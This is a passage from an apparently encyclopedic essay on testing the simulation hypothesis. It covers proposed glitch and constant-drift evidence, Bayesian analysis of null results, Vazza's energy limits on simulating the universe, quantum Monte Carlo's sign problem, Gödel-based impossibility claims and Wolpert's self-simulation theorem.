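The encyclopedia, which specialises in psychical research, treats this claim as provisional because it comes from a private message. The claim is slightly more credible because Chartrand works for the programme and was reporting a failure. We would also expect this result from standard quantum mechanics.

If a careful experiment produced stripes, it would be strong evidence against standard quantum mechanics, but it wouldn't specifically support the simulation hypothesis. The physicists John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner developed the idea that consciousness affects quantum events, and this could be true in base reality. A result without stripes wouldn't show that the world is fully detailed when nobody is looking. Bostrom also thinks simulators would fill in many details only when someone observes them,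 but competent simulators could work out what an unobserved detector would have done and show us a consistent result.

### Changing constants, gravity and glitches

The physicist John Barrow argued that small errors would accumulate in a simulation until the programmers had to correct them. The University of Portsmouth's *How to test if we're living in a computer simulation* reports that he suggested we might notice the corrections if experimental results suddenly contradicted each other, for example because a constant of nature had changed.

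A gradual drift in the physical constants would be weak evidence of a simulation, since some physical theories allow the constants to vary in an unsimulated universe. A sudden jump that laboratories around the world measured at the same moment would be stronger evidence. But simulators who could change a constant could also change the laboratories' records of its old value, or restore an earlier state of the simulation and run it again without the jump. We would probably see the jump only if they were careless or didn't mind our noticing.

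In 2025, the physicist Melvin Vopson argued that gravity may be evidence of a computational universe. On his account, matter clumps together because this reduces the information needed to describe it, much as a program compresses data. Even if gravity does have this effect, it does little to show that we live in a simulation. We already knew that things fall, and they would presumably also fall in base reality, at least if our world is a copy of it. Other physicists, such as Erik Verlinde, have derived gravity from information and entropy without assuming that anyone programmed it.

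Vopson has proposed an experiment to test whether particles store information, and says he has predicted the exact frequencies of the photons it should produce if they do. A positive result would be important for physics, but particles in base reality might store information too. The result would be strong evidence for a simulation only if it were much more probable in a simulation than in an unsimulated world with the same laws.

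Any search for signs of a simulation is difficult because we have never seen base reality and don't know what would look unnatural there. Kipping points out that simulated people couldn't recognise even plainly unnatural events as unphysical. If an error in the program occurred regularly, physicists would describe it with an equation and call it a law. Beane and colleagues mention that the small energy of empty space could be a rounding error from a programmer entering zero with too little precision, but they accept that nobody can test this at present.

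Irregular errors in a simulation would be easier to recognise than regular ones, but people report anomalies for many ordinary reasons. Bostrom notes that our brains usually stop us from noticing the absurdities in our dreams. Simulators with direct access to our brains should find it even easier to stop us from noticing errors in the simulation.

If nobody has seen a real glitch, that may be evidence about what kind of simulation we are in. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* notes that nested simulations should have more glitches, because each level can inherit errors from the one above it and adds to the load on the computers in base reality. But deeper levels may also contain more worlds. Suppose each world creates 100 others, and only a tenth of the worlds at each new level avoid adding glitches. The first level then has 100 worlds, 10 of them free of glitches, and the second has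 10,000, 100 of them free of glitches. A person who has seen no glitches is therefore more likely to be on the second level than the first, even though a larger share of second-level worlds have glitches.

### What a null result shows

A failed search lowers the probability of the simulation hypothesis only to the extent that we expected simulators to leave the trace. Suppose your credence in being simulated is 0.2, and you think 1% of simulated people like us live in worlds with a detectable grid. If a thorough search finds no grid, your credence falls only to about 0.198. If you had thought 60% of them live in such worlds, it would fall to about 0.09.

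A search that finds no grid rules out simulations with a detectable grid. The other kinds of simulation and base reality keep the same probabilities relative to each other. A null result can therefore refute one kind of simulation while barely changing the probability of the general hypothesis. This is likely to be true of grids, because simulators could create far more people with the same computing power without one.

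Someone who defends the simulation hypothesis by saying that capable simulators would hide the evidence can't count a successful search as strong support and a failed one as irrelevant, unless she thought success very unlikely from the start. If she assigned 60% of her credence in the hypothesis to simulations with a detectable grid before the search, she can't lower that share to 1% after the search fails just to keep her credence in the hypothesis from falling.

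The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Because you asked*, calls the simulation hypothesis unfalsifiable. He was responding to news reports that physicists had proved we are not in a simulation. Bostrom says the hypothesis is clearly testable, because some possible observations would make it more or less probable. Both can be right. Simulators with enough control could fake any observation, so no observation can disprove the hypothesis. But an observation that is less probable in a simulation than in base reality would still be evidence against it.

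More specific versions of the simulation hypothesis are easier to refute. Campbell and colleagues predict stripes where quantum mechanics predicts clumps, so if the stripes don't appear, that would be evidence against their version. The claim that a simulator exists makes no such prediction. To derive one, we have to add assumptions about what the simulators want and how they build their simulations, and a failed prediction may only show that one of these assumptions was wrong.

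Bostrom thinks it would be difficult to design a decisive physics experiment, because simulators could fake the results in ways we couldn't detect. He also thinks running one would probably be unwise because, as Greene argues, the simulators might end the simulation if we discovered it. He thinks trying to hack the simulation is foolish because it can't work, and would be even more foolish if it could, like trying to cause a nuclear explosion by smashing two rocks together.

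Tests of the simulation hypothesis have better prospects of advancing ordinary physics than of revealing a simulation. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) review possible signs of advanced technology and endorse the rule that a search for aliens should produce interesting results even if it finds none. By that standard, mapping where the highest-energy cosmic rays come from is worthwhile even if we aren't in a simulation, because astronomers still want to know what produces them.

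## Arguments that our universe cannot be a simulation

Some physicists claim to have ruled out the simulation hypothesis without looking for traces of a program. They argue that simulating our universe would take too much energy, or that no computer could calculate some facts about it. These arguments depend on what a simulation has to contain. A program that simulates a *universe* calculates what every part of it does, whether or not anyone is looking, while one that simulates *experiences* only has to give people what they would see, feel and measure in such a universe. A flight simulator, for example, shows the pilot a cloud without calculating the motion of each droplet.

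### The energy needed to simulate a universe

The astrophysicist Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, combines two physical limits. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region can hold. For a sphere of radius R that contains energy E, counting mass as energy, the maximum is

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The other limit is the least energy a computer must spend to erase one bit at temperature T, which is k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Multiplying the two gives the least energy needed to write a complete description of the sphere. Vazza sets T at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, which keeps the cost low.

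| What the program simulates | Smallest detail | Information | Energy to write it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observable universe | 1.6 × 10^-35 m | 3.5 × 10^124 bits | 9 × 10^101 joules |
| The Earth in full detail | 1.6 × 10^-35 m | 10^75 bits | 3 × 10^52 joules |
| The Earth in reduced detail | 1.2 × 10^-23 m | 1.7 × 10^51 bits | 4 × 10^28 joules |

Simulating the whole universe would take about 3 × 10^30 times the energy that the observable universe contains. To simulate the Earth in full detail, simulators would first have to convert a typical globular cluster, which has hundreds of thousands of stars, entirely into energy. Vazza argues that they would then need about as much energy again for every time step.

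He bases the reduced level of detail on neutrinos, particles that can pass right through the Earth. The most energetic ones that physicists have detected have a wavelength of about 10^-23 metres, and he assumes that a simulation has to resolve this distance throughout the planet. Writing a description this detailed would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, which an advanced civilisation might be able to supply.

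The obstacle is then speed. Vazza's time step is the time light takes to cross the smallest distance, so each simulated second needs about 10^31 operations on every bit. Even the fastest computer he considers, a microscopic black hole, manages fewer than 10^18 per second. One simulated second would take between about 1.3 million and 100 million years. (Vazza converts the lower figure to 14 million years, but this slip doesn't affect his conclusion.)

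A simulation could be slow and still be possible, because the people in it wouldn't notice the delay. Vazza also considers a longer time step of 10^-20 seconds, close to the shortest interval anyone has measured. Each simulated second would then take between 40 seconds and about three hours, so at the faster rate a century of our history would take 4,000 years. Vazza still thinks this is unworkable, because the simulators would have to feed through a microscopic black hole as much power as a galaxy-cluster merger or a quasar produces. But the time required falls enormously if they don't have to follow every neutrino so closely.

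The Bekenstein bound also gives the most information the Earth could hold, rather than the amount needed to describe it. It allows roughly 10^25 bits for each of the Earth's atoms. Vazza accepts that a good description might need fewer bits, but finds a saving of several orders of magnitude implausible. That seems too pessimistic, because most of the planet is rock that nobody will ever examine.

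### What the inhabitants have to see

Bostrom replies that critics wrongly assume his argument requires a fully detailed simulation. His computing estimates already left out whatever the inhabitants wouldn't notice, and he wrote in his 2003 paper that simulating the whole universe at the quantum level is infeasible without radically new physics.

Edge and Brown (2026) responded to Vazza's paper in the same journal with *Commentary: Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. Their essay about the response, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that people can share a consistent world if the program supplies consistent details wherever somebody looks. A preprint, *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View*, similarly proposes a program that saves computing power by responding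 to events and observers.

Vazza anticipated this objection. He admits that physics can't easily rule out a simulation of a single brain. But if several people share a world, their experiences have to agree, and he says this quickly requires a model of the Earth at very small scales once people do experiments. According to the essay, he asserts this without showing it.

The objection seems right, at least for neutrinos. Physicists observe a pattern of light in a detector, such as the one buried in the Antarctic ice. They already generate such patterns on ordinary computers by calculating the chance that a neutrino gets through the Earth and then drawing a random number. They don't have to simulate the rock at a scale of 10^-23 metres. Simulators could do the same and save the result, so that anyone who checked the data later would find the same pattern.

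Under the energy limit Vazza uses, simulating people's brains could take far less energy than simulating the whole Earth. On the highest of Bostrom's estimates, simulating the brains of everyone who has ever lived takes roughly 10^37 operations. If each operation erases one bit at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum energy is about 3 × 10^14 joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in three days. A real computer would need more, and simulating the surroundings would add to the total. But writing Vazza's reduced description of the Earth once takes more than 100 trillion times that minimum.

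The essay also suggests that simulating experience may take little computing because, according to Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, people process only about 10 bits per second. This argument is less convincing because the figure measures how much information people extract from their senses and use, and the brain activity behind it may take far more computing to simulate.

Vazza (2026) replied online to Edge and Brown that he stood by his view. His calculation rules out a complete simulation of our universe run in a universe with the same physics, but not ancestor-simulations of the kind Bostrom described.

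### Quantum systems that are hard to simulate

*Quantized gravitational responses, the sign problem, and quantum complexity*, by the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin, examines whether a particular computing method can work for certain quantum systems. In 2017, some news outlets reported that the physicists had proved we are not living in a simulation, but the paper addresses a narrower question.

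The method, *quantum Monte Carlo*, estimates how many particles behave together by sampling their possible arrangements at random, much as a pollster samples voters. It works well if every arrangement contributes positively to the answer, because the program can then treat the contributions as probabilities. In some systems, positive and negative contributions almost cancel out, which physicists call the *sign problem*.

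If the positive contributions exceed the negative ones by one part in a million, the program needs about a trillion samples to detect the difference, because the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. Adding particles usually makes the cancellation more complete, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of particles.

Physicists can sometimes remove the sign problem by describing the system differently. Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that this is impossible for certain systems if the new description must be local, meaning that each term involves only neighbouring parts. The obstacle is a property related to the *quantum Hall effect*, which appears when electrons move through a thin layer in a strong magnetic field.

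Their result therefore excludes a simulation that uses this method on a classical computer to calculate the behaviour of these systems in full. It leaves open whether another classical method would work. Bostrom replies that simulators could use quantum computers. They could also calculate only the readings that experimenters see. In the ordinary quantum Hall effect, for example, physicists can predict the characteristic values of electrical resistance without tracking the electrons.

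*Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* credits Ringel and Kovrizhin with proving that simulating a few hundred electrons would need more memory than there are atoms in the observable universe. That point is much older, and it concerns storing an exact quantum state on a classical computer. Each additional two-state particle doubles the number of values to store, so 300 particles need 2^300, or about 10^90, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms. Chemists routinely avoid this problem by using approximations.

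Simulators might find it harder to fake the output of a large quantum computer. Such a machine could find the prime factors of an enormous number, and we could check the answer by multiplying them. If somebody in the simulation had made the number by multiplying two primes, the simulators could look up the primes in their records. Otherwise, simulators with only classical computers and no fast way to factor numbers might be unable to supply the answer. A working machine would therefore be evidence against such simulators, but not against simulators with quantum computers.

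### Truths that no program can prove

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". They assume that a theory of quantum gravity would be a *formal system*, with a precise language, a list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. They also assume that the axioms are consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic.

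Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any such system leaves some truths unproved. He constructed a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". A proof of the sentence would make it false, so if the system proves only truths, the sentence has no proof and is therefore true. Adding the sentence as a new axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) explains Gödel's second theorem, which is that a broad class of consistent theories cannot prove their own consistency.

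Faizal and colleagues also use Alfred Tarski's theorem that such a system can't define truth for its own sentences, and a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's. Chaitin measured the complexity of a string of digits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. He showed that a formal system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above some limit. Faizal and colleagues overstate this when they write that every sentence above a certain complexity is undecidable. If n is a number with a trillion random digits, the sentence "n = n" is extremely complex, but its proof takes one line.

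"Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything" argues that a complete account of nature must include something that no algorithm can supply. It adds a non-algorithmic "truth predicate", which certifies truths that a formal system of physical laws can't prove, and claims that this predicate exists in nature. By this argument, a simulation would leave those truths out because it runs an algorithm.

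*Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) points out that the argument from undecidability confuses proving things about a world with producing that world. In the Game of Life, no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. But a laptop can calculate the next state of any finite pattern by counting each cell's neighbours, without working out how the pattern will end. Redden concludes that undecidability would prevent a simulation only if nature had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, and nobody has found a natural process that does.

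Faizal and colleagues cite results of this kind from physics, such as the proof that no algorithm can determine for every system of many quantum particles whether it will reach thermal equilibrium. But a program simulating a cup of tea only has to calculate the tea's temperature at each moment. It doesn't need a general method for predicting the long-term behaviour of every possible system.

Even a process that solved undecidable problems might not expose a simulation. Suppose a crystal glowed whenever someone showed it a computer program that would never stop running. No algorithm can identify all such programs. But simulators with more computing power than the people inside could run each program, and search for proofs about it, for longer than those people ever could. If they still had no answer, they could make the crystal glow. They would sometimes be wrong, but nobody inside could find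 out, so the simulation would still reproduce everything that anyone observed without getting every fact about the crystal right.

Faizal and colleagues also consider only machines equivalent to a Turing machine, an idealised ordinary computer. If nature contained non-algorithmic processes, simulators might be able to build computers that used them.

Their appeal to J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose is a more serious threat to the simulation hypothesis. Lucas and Penrose hold that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no machine can prove. Penrose and Stuart Hameroff link this ability, and consciousness itself, to uncomputable processes in the brain. If they are right, ordinary computers couldn't produce minds like ours, which would rule out pure sims on those computers but not people like Neo, who have biological brains. Aaronson rejects Penrose and Hameroff's theory.

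A well-known objection to the Lucas–Penrose argument is that a mathematician can see that a system's Gödel sentence is true only if she knows the system is consistent. If her own reasoning followed a very complicated set of rules, she might be unable to tell whether those rules were consistent, and so she might have no advantage over a machine.

### Whether a universe can simulate itself

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute starts from the opposite assumption, that a computer can calculate any physical process. In a paper in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity*, he asks whether a universe could contain a computer that simulates that universe, including the computer itself.

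A computer simulating the universe that contains it seems to face an infinite regress, because it would need a description of itself, which would include that description, and so on. According to *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, Lloyd has argued that an exact simulation of the universe would have to be as large as the universe.

Wolpert answers the regress with a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows that a program can obtain its own complete text and compute with it. Short programs that print their own code are simple examples. The program doesn't have to store an endless series of copies, because it can generate each one when needed. Wolpert concludes that it is mathematically possible for us to be in a simulation that we ourselves are running.

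Such a simulation could only simulate the past and could never run ahead of the universe it copied. If it could run ahead, we might use it to predict whether a lamp would be on at noon and then wire the lamp to do the opposite, making the prediction false. Vidal and colleagues cite Wolpert's work for the possibility that our future selves are simulating us.

Wolpert's result removes an objection to the simulation hypothesis, although an online post, *Debunking Simulation Hypothesis* (2025), presents the paper as a refutation. The result doesn't show that anyone has built such a simulation. It also doesn't contradict Vazza, because Kleene's theorem sets no limit on memory or energy. A self-simulating universe may be logically possible even if ours doesn't have enough energy to simulate itself.

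Wolpert also holds that if two identical instances of us existed, one simulated and one not, it would be meaningless to ask which was really us. Elga would presumably disagree, since the Dr. Evil of his thought experiment has good reason to ask whether he is the duplicate who faces torture. The question seems to matter whenever something could happen to one instance but not the other, such as the simulation being switched off.

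### The cost of allowing any physics

Bostrom also replies to Vazza that the physics of base reality might permit much more powerful computers than our physics does. Even then, he thinks we would probably not be in a fully detailed simulation, because simulators could run a much larger number of simplified ones with the same computing power.

Vazza accepts that a simulation might be possible in a universe with different physics. He generated a million imaginary universes with the same equations as ours, varying six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, across 20 orders of magnitude. In some of them, simulators could run the reduced version of the Earth quickly enough and with a reasonable amount of power. The constants in these universes differ from ours by orders of magnitude, and he doesn't know whether any of them could support life. If the laws themselves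 are different, he thinks we can't say anything about what simulators could do. We would be like conscious characters in the video game *Pac-Man*, who would measure energy in "Power Pellets" and never suspect that there was a third dimension.

Appealing to unknown physics weakens the argument for the simulation hypothesis because, as Birch argued, the computers in base reality might also be much weaker than our physics would suggest. Defenders of the hypothesis can't consistently use our physics to show that simulations are feasible but ignore it when it implies that they would need too much computing power. Bostrom's main reply, that simulators need only produce convincing experiences, avoids this problem because simulating brains is feasible even under our physics.

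The main reply also makes the hypothesis predict less. Suppose that simulators with only classical computers would, with a probability of 0.9, let our quantum computers fail beyond a certain size, and that the probability of such a failure in base reality is 0.1. A failure would then multiply the odds that we are in their simulation rather than in base reality by nine, and a success would divide them by nine. Now suppose that other simulators can fake any result and want to copy base reality faithfully. Failure would be as likely in their simulation as in base reality, so neither result would change the odds that we are in it. The same would be true of any other experiment with quantum computers.
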